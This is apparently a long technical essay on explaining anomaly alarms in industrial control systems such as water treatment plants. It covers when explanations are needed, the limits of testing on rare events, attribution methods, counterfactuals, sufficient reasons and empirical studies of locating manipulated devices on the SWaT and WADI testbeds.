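The 2025 version also requires fewer explanations. A doctor still checks the explanation for every case. In a factory, where thousands of images may arrive each day, a person reviews only the images that trigger a warning and spot-checks explanations, perhaps once per shift. Wiggerthale and Reich acknowledged in 2024 that many explanation methods are too slow to check every prediction in applications such as detecting network intrusions.

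### Should the model be interpretable instead?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin holds that high-stakes decisions need interpretable models, and that post-hoc explanations of opaque models are a poor substitute. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) quotes her core argument that an explanation completely faithful to what the model computes would equal the model and make the model unnecessary. Every post-hoc explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and its reader does not know where. Experiments have found that some of these explanations mislead people.

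Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring reply that an inexact description can still be useful. Scientists learn from idealised models they know to be false, and doctors rely on colleagues' explanations, even though these may not match how the colleagues reached their judgements.

A narrower reply is that Rudin's argument applies only to explanations of everything the model computes. Suppose an operator reads that the tank alarm would not have sounded if the valve signal had been "open". This explanation covers one change to one input, and an engineer can confirm it by rerunning the classifier with that change. It can be completely accurate and still far simpler than the model.

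The case for interpretable models depends partly on how much accuracy they lose. Rudin thinks the loss is often small or absent. Wala (2024), in *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, prefers interpretable models for controlling and monitoring infrastructure, and recommends generalised additive models. Such a model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. A model of water demand might have one curve for temperature and another for the time of day, and an operator can read the effect of each from a graph. Wala cites a comparison on twelve datasets in which additive models did best on five, though the differences were very small overall.

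A simple additive model would have trouble with the tank, because a rising level is suspicious only when the valve is shut, and separate curves for level and valve cannot express that combination. Engineers could solve this by giving the model the difference between the expected and measured change in level as an input. If this model performed about as well as an opaque one, they should choose it, as Jia and colleagues also recommend.

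Even so, an interpretable model only removes doubt about what the classifier did, and not about whether the readings are genuine.

### Relying on tested performance

The best-known argument against requiring explanations comes from the philosopher Alex John London, whom Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) summarise and reply to in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and they still do not know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. London thinks they were right to prescribe these drugs, because whether a treatment works matters more to patients than whether their doctor knows why. Less accurate models put patients at risk, so London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless some other assured benefit makes up for the risk.

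Plausible explanations have also done harm in medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they had a theory of why removing more tissue should prevent recurrence. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong.

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues, who study machine learning in medicine, reach a similar practical conclusion, that thorough testing of a system protects patients better than explanations of its individual outputs do.

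Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply that an accurate model does not necessarily make patients healthier. Clinicians may ignore a system they do not understand, so a less accurate one that they understand could lead to better results. They cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted software only to point out suspicious areas of an image, and did not need it to be very accurate. Whether an interpretable system produces better results will vary between hospitals, and only trials with real users can settle it.

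The comparison with aspirin also has weaknesses when applied to a water plant. Nobody could have demanded a mechanism for lithium because nobody knew one. Engineers understand the physics of a tank well, though, and can check whether an alarm is consistent with it. Aspirin has also had a very large number of users, while the events that matter most at the plant are rare.

### What a clean test record can prove

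Rare events limit what testing can show, and the limit is easy to calculate. Suppose that a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The probability of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. To show that it is below one in 10,000, engineers need 30,000 trials without a failure.

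A factory that inspects thousands of steel parts a day can collect 30,000 trials within weeks, but the water plant cannot. To show that the classifier misses no more than 1% of false readings, the plant's engineers would need 300 false readings, and the classifier would have to catch every one. At one false reading a week, this would take almost six years. They could save time by creating false readings artificially, but the result would then depend on how closely these resemble real faults and attacks.

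The uncertainty is greater for each particular kind of fault. If slow drift in the sensor causes 4% of false readings, only 12 of the 300 are cases of drift. Even if the classifier catches all 12, it could still miss up to 22% of drift cases.

The conditions also have to stay the same. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) defines reliability as dependable performance over a stated period under stated operating conditions, and points out that average accuracy on a benchmark does not measure this. If the plant replaces its pump in the fourth year, the engineers can't simply pool the trials from before and after the change.

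A well-measured rate can still be the wrong one for a particular alarm. Of the tank classifier's 1,095 alarms, 95 are right. Suppose that 400 alarms sound just after the pump starts, when the water is choppy, and that only 4 of those are right. An alarm just after a pump start then has a 1% chance of being right, and any other alarm has a 13% chance (91 out of 695). The 1% chance is below the 4.8% limit for a shutdown, but the overall rate of 8.7% is above it, so relying on the overall rate would cause a needless shutdown after nearly every pump-start alarm.

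An explanation could help by showing which group an alarm belongs to. If the explanation mentions the choppy water, the operator can use the 1% figure. This only works if someone has counted how often past alarms of that kind were right. The operator might also be able to identify the group just as well from the pump's log.

Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, find limitations both in explaining every decision and in relying on accuracy alone. They recommend adding institutional explanations, which describe how the developers made design choices, tried to avoid bias and worked with the system's users. At the water plant, the operator would find it very useful to know that the supplier had tested the classifier only on tanks with a different pump, which an explanation of a single alarm would not reveal.

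### Should anyone delegate a decision that needs reasons?

The philosopher Scott Robbins thinks that the demand for explanations should apply to decisions rather than to machines. In his view, only some decisions need reasons, and people should not hand those to an opaque system. He also argues that people can judge whether an explanation is acceptable only if they already know which considerations should count. But if they know that, they could write the rules themselves and would not need machine learning.

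The dilemma seems overstated. Engineers at the water plant know that the level, the flow and the valve position should matter, but they may not know how much each reading normally varies. A classifier can learn that variation from data, while the engineers check that it uses the right readings.

Robbins's main point applies to the tank alarm. The classifier only flags the window, and the operator decides what to do. An operator who shuts the plant down because the gauge disagreed with the sensor can give that as a good reason without mentioning the classifier. In their review of the arguments in medicine, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) similarly find a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but no equally good case against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

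In practice, the distinction can be unclear. An operator who has no gauge and shuts down at every alarm has effectively delegated the decision to the classifier.

### Do people meet the same standard?

John Zerilli and colleagues object that people demand more from machines than from one another. They write, in a passage that Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard quote, that people are often mistaken about their own motives and reasoning, and hide this by inventing reasons afterwards. If hospitals and plants accept decisions from such people, it seems unfair to reject a machine because it cannot explain itself.

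*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) is a field study of how well professionals explain their decisions about alarms. It was carried out with a security operations centre (SOC), a team that monitors computer networks and investigates alarms. This one is in German-speaking Europe and also monitors industrial controllers. Twelve full-time analysts each had 30 minutes to examine six alarms that their centre had received some weeks earlier. They used their normal tools, without AI, to decide whether each alarm was true or false, and wrote down why.

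The analysts got 60 of the 72 decisions right, or 83%. They wrote explanations for 57 of these 60, but only 22 of the explanations, or 39%, gave the actual cause. The gap was widest for an alarm set off by permitted traffic from software developers. Eleven analysts correctly called it a false alarm, but only one could explain why. Some of the others confirmed that it had just felt normal. Neither long experience nor high confidence guaranteed a good explanation.

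The 83% is less impressive than it sounds, because four of the six alarms were false and an analyst who called every alarm false would have scored 67%. The paper also classifies one of the six as a false alarm but describes it in a footnote as a true one. The study used twelve people from one centre and six hand-picked alarms, so the percentages could easily be different elsewhere, and Moosmann and colleagues do not claim that they generalise. Most of the analysts said they needed more time. Some may have known the cause and described it badly.

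The study also measured something slightly different from what Zerilli and colleagues have in mind, because reviewers judged whether each explanation gave the cause of the alarm, not whether it matched the analyst's real thinking. An analyst who wrote that the traffic looked normal may have been reporting their thoughts accurately, but the reviewers would have marked the explanation inadequate.

Still, a supervisor who rejected every decision that came without a correct explanation would have caught all nine wrong decisions (the analysts skipped the other three), but would also have rejected 38 right ones. A missing or poor explanation was therefore weak evidence that an analyst was wrong. This partly supports Zerilli and colleagues, since competent people can make good decisions they cannot explain.

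There are also reasons to treat machines more strictly. A supervisor can ask an analyst a follow-up question or send them to look something up. The three analysts who performed best did this kind of checking unprompted, comparing several parts of the logs with the centre's equipment database. If a supplier installed the same classifier in a hundred plants, one flaw would cause the same mistake in all of them, while a hundred human operators would make more varied mistakes. These differences justify more testing and more independent checks for machines, but not necessarily an explanation for every output.

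### When to require an explanation

For the operator, an explanation is worth waiting for only if it could change what they do. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a similar test for people who assess AI systems. If the evidence leaves several credible possibilities, they should ask whether the same action would be justified under each.

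**Is there an independent check?** Once the operator has read the gauge, the tank alarm does not need an explanation. If the gauge disagrees with the sensor, an implausible explanation lowers the probability of a false reading only from 90% to about 82%, still far above the limit for a shutdown. If the gauge agrees, a plausible explanation hardly raises the probability. Both results assume that a misleading explanation does not make a misread gauge more likely. Without a gauge, an explanation is more useful, partly because it can show a technician which instruments to inspect.

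**How much time is there?** An operator with thirty seconds cannot use an explanation that takes two minutes to read. Wiggerthale and Reich warn that users defending a network or steering a vehicle remotely can lose valuable time if they stop to confirm a prediction. The security analysts had about five minutes per alarm, and most found this too short. When time is this limited, people can instead study explanations of past alarms during training.

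**Can the action be reversed?** *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* also tells assessors to consider whether anyone can detect an error and reverse its consequences. The operator can restart a pump after a needless shutdown but can't undo a flood, so it makes sense to shut down first and look for an explanation later. When a surgeon is deciding whether to remove an organ, operating and waiting may both do permanent harm, so if there is time, an explanation is worth reading even if it provides only a little evidence.

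**Can the operator override the system?** If a system closes a valve by itself within a second, nobody can use an explanation before the valve closes. Safety then depends on testing before installation and on a fallback controller. Engineers and accident investigators can still use explanations afterwards.

**Is anyone owed reasons?** A person may deserve reasons even if giving them would not improve the decision. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) discusses the view that AI used in high-stakes settings must be explainable to be legitimate. It also reports the objection that human medical decisions are often opaque. Still, a patient refused a treatment needs to know the grounds to contest them, and some laws require organisations to give reasons. The explanation then has to be accurate, or the patient will contest the wrong thing. A tank alarm does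 not judge anybody, but if a shutdown cuts off a hospital's water, the hospital may be owed the plant's reasons for shutting down. Those reasons need not include how the classifier works.

The answers can point in different directions, so they have to be weighed together. The following table applies them to four invented cases.

| Decision | Circumstances | Explanation before acting? |
|---|---|---|
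| Tank alarm with a sight glass nearby | The operator has a few minutes and can override the system | No, the operator should read the gauge |
| Tank alarm at a remote site with no second gauge | The operator can override the system, but a technician is an hour away | Yes, if the operator can read it before the tank might overflow |
| Automatic valve closure | The system acts within a second and nobody can override it | No, but engineers should be able to obtain one afterwards |
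| Refusal of a medical treatment | The doctor has several days, and a mistake could do permanent harm | Yes, and the patient should also receive the reasons |

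## Producing an explanation of one decision

Anyone who wants an explanation of an alarm has to decide whose question it should answer, what to compare the event with, which method to use and how long the reader can wait. These choices matter because two methods can give different but correct explanations of the same alarm.

### Whose question is it?

A technician on the way to the tank wants to know which instruments to inspect. An engineer who may retrain the classifier wants to know how strongly each reading affected its output. A patient refused a treatment wants to know what would have to change for the hospital to approve it.

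*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) separates explanations that answer "Why?" from those that answer "Why not?". For the tank, a "Why?" explanation lists readings that were enough to set off the alarm, and a "Why not?" explanation lists readings that would have to be different for the alarm not to sound. The best-known methods provide neither and instead calculate how much each reading contributed.

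### What the event is compared with

A reading contributes to an alarm only relative to some other situation, called the baseline. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.5 and only two of the plant's readings, the level and the flow, are abnormal during the alarm. An engineer reruns the classifier with one or both set back to normal.

| Level reading | Flow reading | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 0.05 | No |
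| Abnormal | Normal | 0.45 | No |
| Normal | Abnormal | 0.15 | No |
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 0.95 | Yes |

The engineer still has to decide what "normal" means, which could be the average for the past year, the same hour yesterday or the previous minute. Suppose the flow reading was already abnormal a minute ago, when the score was 0.15. Only the level has changed since then, so it accounts for the whole rise of 0.80 when the previous minute is the baseline. Both readings contribute if the baseline is an ordinary day. A technician who saw only the comparison with the previous minute might not inspect the flow meter.

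Mixing real and baseline readings can also create a combination that could never occur in the plant, such as a fast-rising level with no inflow. The classifier still scores such windows, but nobody has tested it on them.

### Attribution

An attribution assigns each reading a share of the score. One simple way to calculate the shares is to return one reading at a time to normal and measure how far the score falls. Restoring the level lowers it by 0.80, and restoring the flow lowers it by 0.50. These add up to 1.30, but the score rose by only 0.90. The method counts some of the rise twice, because the two abnormal readings together raise the score by much more than their separate effects combined.

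Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, solve this by averaging over every order in which the readings could have become abnormal:

- If the level changes first, it adds 0.40, and the flow then adds 0.50.
- If the flow changes first, it adds 0.10, and the level then adds 0.80.

The level's Shapley value is the average of 0.40 and 0.80, which is 0.60. The flow's value is the average of 0.50 and 0.10, which is 0.30. The two values add up to the full 0.90.

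For n inputs, let v(S) be the score when the inputs in the set S have their actual values and all others have their baseline values. The Shapley value of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Calculating Shapley values exactly takes 2ⁿ scores, which is four for two readings but over two quadrillion for the 51 variables in the SWaT water-treatment data. Programs therefore estimate the values from random samples. *Explaining Classifiers Trained on Raw Hierarchical Multiple-Instance Data* (Pevný, Lisý and colleagues, 2022) does this for the closely related Banzhaf values, which give every set S the same weight. The program repeatedly keeps a random part of the input and runs the classifier on it. The estimate for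 each item is the average score with the item minus the average score without it. Using Shapley values instead made a negligible difference. Because the samples are random, explaining the same alarm twice can give slightly different numbers.

Shapley values also leave out how the readings combine. A different classifier could score 0.65 with only the level abnormal and 0.35 with only the flow abnormal, and otherwise match the table. Its Shapley values would also be 0.60 and 0.30, but the abnormal level would be enough to set off the alarm by itself, which it is not in the plant's classifier. An operator who sees only the Shapley values can't tell whether the abnormal level was enough by itself.

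A local linear model is a simple formula that imitates the classifier near one input. LIME, the best-known method of this kind, makes many altered copies of the input, runs the classifier on them and fits a weighted sum to the scores, counting the closest copies most. The weights in the sum are the explanation. If the program used just the four combinations in the table and counted them equally, the best fit would be:

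score ≈ −0.05 + 0.60 × level + 0.30 × flow

In the formula, each reading is 1 if abnormal and 0 if normal. When only the level is abnormal, the formula predicts a score of 0.55, which would raise an alarm, but the classifier's actual score is 0.45, which does not. A weighted sum cannot represent two readings that strengthen each other's effect. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIME, the Shapley-based method SHAP and integrated gradients all assume that a network is close to linear around the input.

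Gradients are the cheapest option for a neural network. The gradient is the slope of the score with respect to each reading, and a single backward pass through the network gives all the slopes at once. The program needs access to the inside of the model, which a supplier may not allow. Suppose the score changes smoothly between the four combinations:

score = 0.05 + 0.40 × level + 0.10 × flow + 0.40 × level × flow

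At the alarm, the slopes are 0.80 for the level and 0.50 for the flow. These slopes describe only the effect of small changes in the readings. If a score has levelled off near its maximum, every slope can be close to zero, even for the readings that caused the alarm. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the slopes along a straight path from the baseline to the actual readings. For this formula they give 0.60 and 0.30, the same as the Shapley values, but the two methods often give different results for more complicated models.

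### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a change to the input that would have changed the output. Restoring the flow reading lowers the score to 0.45 and restoring the level reading lowers it to 0.15, so either change would have cancelled the alarm.

Programs usually look for the smallest change that works. Artelt, Vrachimis and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks*, define the closest counterfactual as the input that minimises:

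(error relative to the desired output) + C × (distance from the original input)

The constant C sets how heavily the program penalises large changes. The result also depends on how the program measures distance. If it counts the readings that change, the level and the flow tie, because either explanation changes only one reading. If it measures how far a reading has to move, the level is the smaller change. With the smooth formula above, the level has to move just over 56% of the way back to normal, while the flow has to move over 90%.

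Several different changes to an input are often tied as the smallest that would change the model's result. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, tried to list all of these changes, called closest counterfactuals, for 3,755 predictions by models made of many decision trees. The search reached its five-minute limit in 428 cases. In the rest, the median number of closest counterfactuals was 19 and the highest was 17,697. A reader who sees only one of them may think it is the only way to change the result.

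Readers can also mistake a counterfactual for advice. Artelt and colleagues give the example of a bank that would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned $500 more a month and had no second credit card. The applicant can try to change both. But at the plant, "the alarm would not have sounded with a normal flow reading" describes the numbers that reached the classifier. Forging the flow reading would also cancel the alarm, without changing the condition of the tank.

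### Leaks and sensor faults in a water network

Artelt and colleagues use counterfactuals to help people distinguish a leaking pipe from a broken sensor. Their method has four steps:

1. A linear formula predicts the pressure at each sensor from the readings of the other sensors. An alarm sounds if any prediction is wrong by more than a threshold.
2. After an alarm, the program searches the records of fault-free operation for the readings closest to the current ones that would not have set off the alarm.
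3. The program subtracts the current readings from the recorded ones. The result, which Artelt and colleagues call a fingerprint, shows how much each sensor's reading would have to change.
4. A small decision tree uses the fingerprint to classify the event as a leak or a sensor fault. It learns to do this from simulated events.

Searching real records ensures that the counterfactual is a state the network has actually been in. An unrestricted search might suggest a negative pressure.

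Sensor faults and pipe leaks have different fingerprints on a map. If a sensor is faulty, most of the change is at that sensor. If a pipe leaks, several sensors have to change, and the one nearest the leak changes most. An engineer can see this difference without understanding the formulas.

Artelt and colleagues tested the method on simulated versions of two benchmark networks. On Hanoi, which had four pressure sensors and one flow sensor, the decision tree recognised 93% of sensor faults from their fingerprints. A tree that used the raw prediction errors recognised only 17%, because it classified nearly every event as a leak. On part of the larger L-Town network, with 29 pressure sensors, the tree recognised 91% of small leaks with fingerprints and 32% without them, but fingerprints made almost no difference for sensor faults. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares each event with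 past examples, did about as well on L-Town without fingerprints.

So a fingerprint can help a simple program diagnose a fault. Artelt and colleagues have not yet tested whether it also helps human operators. The method handles only the kinds of event in its training data, which did not include tampering. A forged reading at a single sensor would probably produce the fingerprint of a sensor fault, which would still send a technician to the right place.

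### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are, and that would lose this guarantee if any value were removed. Another sufficient reason for the same output may contain fewer values. For the tank alarm, the sufficient reason is the abnormal level and the abnormal flow together. The abnormal level alone is not enough, because the score drops to 0.45 if the flow is normal, and the abnormal flow alone is not enough either.

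Ignatiev and colleagues use a rule that connects sufficient reasons with counterfactuals. Every sufficient reason must include at least one reading from each minimal set of readings whose change can cancel the alarm. Otherwise, changing that set could stop the alarm while leaving every reading in the sufficient reason the same. At the plant, changing either the level or the flow alone can cancel the alarm, so the sufficient reason must include both.

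Nobody can test every combination of values by running the classifier, so these methods use a solver. This is a program that either proves a statement about the model for a whole range of inputs or finds an exception. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, go through the inputs one at a time:

1. Let one input vary, along with any inputs already found to be irrelevant, and keep the rest fixed.
2. Ask the solver whether any of the permitted values would change the output.
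3. If the solver proves that none would, mark the input as irrelevant. If it finds an exception, add the input to the sufficient reason.
4. Repeat until every input has had its turn.

Each exception is also a counterfactual, so the method produces both kinds of explanation. The order of the inputs affects the result. On images of handwritten digits, sufficient reasons averaged 181 pixels when the method started with the pixels that influenced the network least, and 294 when the order was random.

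Wu and colleagues also applied the method to a network that uses a camera on the wing to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline. The sufficient reasons included the painted lines, as expected, but also some bare tarmac at the bottom of the picture. Wu and colleagues interpret this as the network needing evidence of where the centreline is absent as well as where it is present.

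The main drawback is speed, because the solver's running time may grow exponentially with the size of the network. VeriX took about three minutes to explain a digit and 14 minutes to explain a traffic sign, while LIME took less than ten seconds for either. Bassan and colleagues speed up the search by merging neurons that behave alike. They build the smaller network so that any explanation sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. If checking the smaller network doesn't settle whether an explanation is sufficient, they enlarge the network and try again.

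The next table shows recent results by network size, measured in hidden units. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) explains decisions about images of handwritten digits. Ignatiev and colleagues explained decisions about rows of data with 7 to 60 inputs, which are closer to what a plant classifier receives.

| Study | Hidden units | Average time per decision |
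|---|---|---|
| Ignatiev and colleagues | 24 | 0.3 seconds |
| De Palma and colleagues | 20 | 21 seconds |
| De Palma and colleagues | 100 | 48 seconds |
| De Palma and colleagues | About 25,000 | 10 minutes |
| De Palma and colleagues | About 230,000 | 74 minutes |

The images take longer even on a tiny network because each has 784 pixels, and the solver may have to consider them one by one. These methods should therefore be able to explain the decisions of a small classifier with a few dozen plant readings. A classifier that receives every reading from the past minute separately would take longer because it would have many more inputs.

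The results for the largest network are also incomplete. De Palma and colleagues gave the solver 60 seconds for each question and marked a pixel as "unknown" if it ran out of time. On average, 249 of the 784 pixels were unknown, even though this network had received special training that makes such proofs easier.

The guarantees also differ. Each counterfactual from Ignatiev and colleagues comes with a list of inputs that must stay fixed, and the change then works whatever values the other inputs take. In their neural networks, the median counterfactual changed one input and held 17 fixed, which is a lot for an operator to read.

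VeriX and the method of De Palma and colleagues let the free inputs move only a set distance from their actual values. This limit can make the guarantee too weak to be useful. Suppose each tank reading can move only 5% of the way back to normal. Under the smooth formula, the score never falls below 0.88, so the alarm sounds for any readings within that range. Neither reading has to stay fixed, so the sufficient reason is empty.

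Pevný and colleagues use a faster method that needs no solver. Their program ranks the parts of a record by importance, then searches for a small subset that the classifier still labels the same way when the rest is missing. For one device on a computer network, the manufacturer's name "Sonos, Inc." could be enough for the classifier to label it an audio device. The program only tests the subset with the other parts missing, so adding different data could still change the label.

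The attribution, the counterfactuals and the sufficient reason for the tank alarm all describe the classifier correctly. But they all come from the same four scores, so none of them can show whether someone tampered with the sensor.

### Reading the explanation from the model

An interpretable model needs no separate explanation method. For example, a decision tree that checks the level and then the flow would give the same decisions as the table, and the path through the tree would be the sufficient reason. The path would not show that the level raised the score more than the flow did.

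Even a simple model's explanation can be longer than necessary. Suppose a decision tree first checks whether it is daytime, then makes the same two checks on either branch. The path for a daytime alarm includes the time of day, even though the alarm would also have sounded at night. Marques-Silva argues that people should compute sufficient reasons for supposedly interpretable models too, because these models can include any amount of redundant information. This calculation is fast for decision trees.

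### Accounts written by language models

A language model can turn any of these results into sentences and, unlike the other methods, suggest causes and next steps. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* describes such a system in detail. One language model writes short descriptions of how each sensor normally behaves when a given valve or pump is in a given state. When an alarm sounds, another language model receives the detector's output, the current state of the equipment and the relevant descriptions. It picks out the expectation that the sensor's behaviour contradicts most.

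In an example from the SWaT testbed, the system correctly flagged a valve as suspect. According to the attack log, the attacker had forced the valve open, which made the tank overflow. This one case doesn't show how often the system's suggestions are right.

The language model in this system normally explains decisions without changing them. But if the detector can't match the plant's state to anything in its records, the language model also decides whether the window is abnormal. An operator should know when this has happened, because the explanation then comes from the same model that made the decision.

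A written account can also mix calculated results with guesses. For the tank alarm, a language model might write that the level and flow readings were both abnormal, that the level contributed more, and that someone had probably forced the inlet valve open. An engineer can check the statements about the readings against the four scores, but the statement about the valve is a guess that nothing the classifier calculated would support. Plants could reduce confusion by displaying calculated results separately from suggested causes.

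### How much time is there?

Rerunning the tank classifier four times takes a fraction of a second, so the operator could see the table almost as soon as the alarm sounds. With more inputs, the program could restore each reading separately, which needs only one run per reading. This finds any single reading whose restoration would cancel the alarm, but misses cases where two readings have to change together.

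Explaining a decision takes longer in larger systems. *PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) adds explanations to a detector that searches computer logs for intruders. Its three methods take one to five seconds per logged event. An alert can involve thousands of events, so the program explains only the 25 most anomalous ones in each 15-minute window, plus the events around up to 20 suspicious files or processes. A full explanation can still take tens of seconds. Dhanuka and Rastogi describe it as suitable for investigation after an alert rather than for live use, and suggest calculating parts of it in advance.

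They also found that some of their explanations made false alarms look justified. In one case the detector had flagged harmless but unusual maintenance, and the explanation correctly pointed to the unusual activity. An analyst who knew about the maintenance could have used that explanation to dismiss the alert.

If the plant stores the readings and the exact version of the classifier, engineers can also run a solver the next day or repeat the attribution with several baselines.

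## Testing whether an explanation is correct

An explanation of the tank alarm can be correct by accurately describing how the classifier arrived at its score, which researchers call faithfulness, or by pointing to what went wrong in the plant.

An explanation can be faithful to the classifier without helping the technician find the fault, or help without being faithful. When an attacker forges the valve signal, for example, a faithful explanation can send the technician to a level sensor that is working. A program that printed "check the inlet valve" at every alarm would direct the technician to the fault whenever the valve was the cause, even though it used no information about the classifier.

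### Checking the explanation against the model

Engineers can test faithfulness by rerunning the classifier. They set the readings that the explanation names back to normal and see whether the score falls by as much as the explanation implies. For the tank alarm with a score of 0.95, the Shapley values were 0.60 for the level and 0.30 for the flow:

| Readings restored to normal | Sum of their Shapley values | Actual fall in the score |
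|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Flow | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.96. Even exact Shapley values fall short of a perfect 1 here, because a sum can't represent how the two abnormal readings strengthen each other's effect.

Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, for a neural network that sorts security alerts at a university in Estonia. They explained the same 2,000 alerts with four attribution methods. DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with a reference level, had the highest average correlation at 0.76, followed by LIME at 0.42, SHAP at 0.40 and integrated gradients at 0.18.

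The result also depends on how researchers measure faithfulness. Kalakoti and colleagues checked whether the network's probability kept rising as they added inputs in order of importance. On this measure, integrated gradients rose from last place on the correlation to second, and LIME dropped from second to last.

They then compared the explanations with five features that the university's security analysts considered important. DeepLIFT did best again, ranking about 68% of the analysts' features near the top. But the analysts had chosen one list for all alerts. A program that named those five features every time would have scored 100%, so the comparison can't show whether an explanation found the cause of a particular alert.

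### Finding the manipulated device

To test whether explanations find the fault, researchers need events whose cause they know. Two testbeds in Singapore provide them: SWaT, which treats water, and WADI, which distributes it. The people who run these plants attacked them deliberately and recorded which sensors and actuators they had manipulated. (Actuators are devices such as pumps and valves that act on the process.)

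Early results looked good but covered few attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai reported that the readings with the largest prediction errors located eight of ten attacks on SWaT. They did not evaluate the other 22 attacks in the dataset. Hwang and Lee tested only two attacks, on a different dataset.

Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) ran a much larger test in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*. They drew 67 manipulations from attacks on the two testbeds, counting each device separately when an attack manipulated several at once. They added 89 more on a simulated chemical plant, changing one sensor or actuator at a time and letting the simulated process react.

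They trained five detectors. Two are statistical and model each reading separately. The other three are neural networks that predict every reading from the previous 50 time steps, and sound an alarm when the total prediction error is too large. The simplest explanation of such an alarm ranks the readings by their own prediction errors. Fung and colleagues recorded where the manipulated device came in this ranking when the alarm first sounded:

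| Detector | Manipulations detected | Device ranked first | Device in the top ten | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model (statistical) | 128 | 8% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD (statistical) | 130 | 18% | 47% | 0.304 |
| Convolutional network | 103 | 39% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU network | 86 | 30% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM network | 113 | 24% | 66% | 0.171 |

The average position is the device's rank divided by the number of readings, so lower is better and a random order would give about 0.5. On a plant with 51 readings, like SWaT, 0.187 means ninth or tenth place. All five rankings were better than random, but even the best detector ranked the wrong device first in 61% of cases. The statistical detectors probably did worse because they do not account for the connections between readings. When one device misbehaves and the rest of the plant responds, the responses look just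 as abnormal as the cause.

Fung and colleagues also adapted eight attribution methods to the neural networks. In a first, easy test, they altered a single reading by two standard deviations and made it the only source of error. SHAP, saliency maps and LEMNA did well. Saliency maps use the slope of the error with respect to each reading, and LEMNA is a relative of LIME designed for security software. With the convolutional network on SWaT, SHAP and saliency maps gave the altered reading an average rank of 2.6, compared with 16.4 for the ranking by prediction error.

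On the full set of attacks and simulated manipulations, the order reversed. The three methods had average positions between 0.19 and 0.26 when the alarm sounded, worse than the simple ranking for every network. The easy test had shown that the methods could trace an error through the model, but it left out the rest of the plant, which reacts to a manipulation and produces errors of its own.

### Why explanations fail when the alarm sounds

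Much of the problem is timing. When an alarm comes in the first few seconds of an attack, the window of data is almost entirely normal, so the attribution method has little evidence of the attack to use. When the alarm comes late, other parts of the plant have already reacted. In one SWaT attack, the attackers raised the reading of a chemical sensor, which made the plant shut down its reverse-osmosis stage. One network took more than 100 seconds to detect the attack, and by then many readings had drifted from their expected values.

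LEMNA's explanations were worse for early alarms. Of the convolutional network's 103 alarms, 52 came within the first 50 time steps of the manipulation. LEMNA's average position for those was 0.388, compared with about 0.1 for later alarms. A plant that makes its detector react faster may therefore get worse explanations.

Fung and colleagues repeated the calculation with a window that began exactly when the manipulation did. The results for the convolutional network were:

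| Ranking method | At the alarm | At the alarm, leaving out early alarms | Window starts with the manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.187 | 0.121 | 0.164 |
| Saliency map | 0.257 | 0.209 | 0.164 |
| SHAP | 0.224 | 0.168 | 0.167 |
| LEMNA | 0.246 | 0.101 | 0.112 |

An operator couldn't use the last column live without knowing when the attack began, but an investigator working from stored data could try several starting points. With the right window, the attribution methods worked about as well on manipulations the detector had missed as on those it caught.

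How well each method works also depends on the type of device. For the neural networks, ranking by prediction error worked much better for manipulated sensors, with an average position of about 0.16, than for manipulated actuators, with an average of at least 0.31. The attribution methods did best on actuators with a continuous setting, with average positions of 0.06 or better, and had trouble only with on/off actuators, with averages between 0.25 and 0.33. Fung and colleagues think the likely reason is that the methods treat "on" and "off" as ordinary numbers. A slope describes what would happen if a valve signal rose slightly from 0, but an on/off valve has no such state. At the tank, both the valve and the pump send on/off signals.

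Because different methods failed on different attacks, Fung and colleagues combined prediction error, saliency maps and LEMNA. They weighted the scores equally for sensors and gave saliency maps and LEMNA more weight for actuators. The combination beat each method alone, and worked best 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. For the LSTM network on SWaT, the ten top-ranked readings left out the manipulated device roughly 40% of the time with prediction error alone and roughly 20% with the best combination. These figures probably overstate the gain somewhat, because the researchers chose the weights and the delay on the same attacks that they used to measure it.

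### Later results on the same attacks

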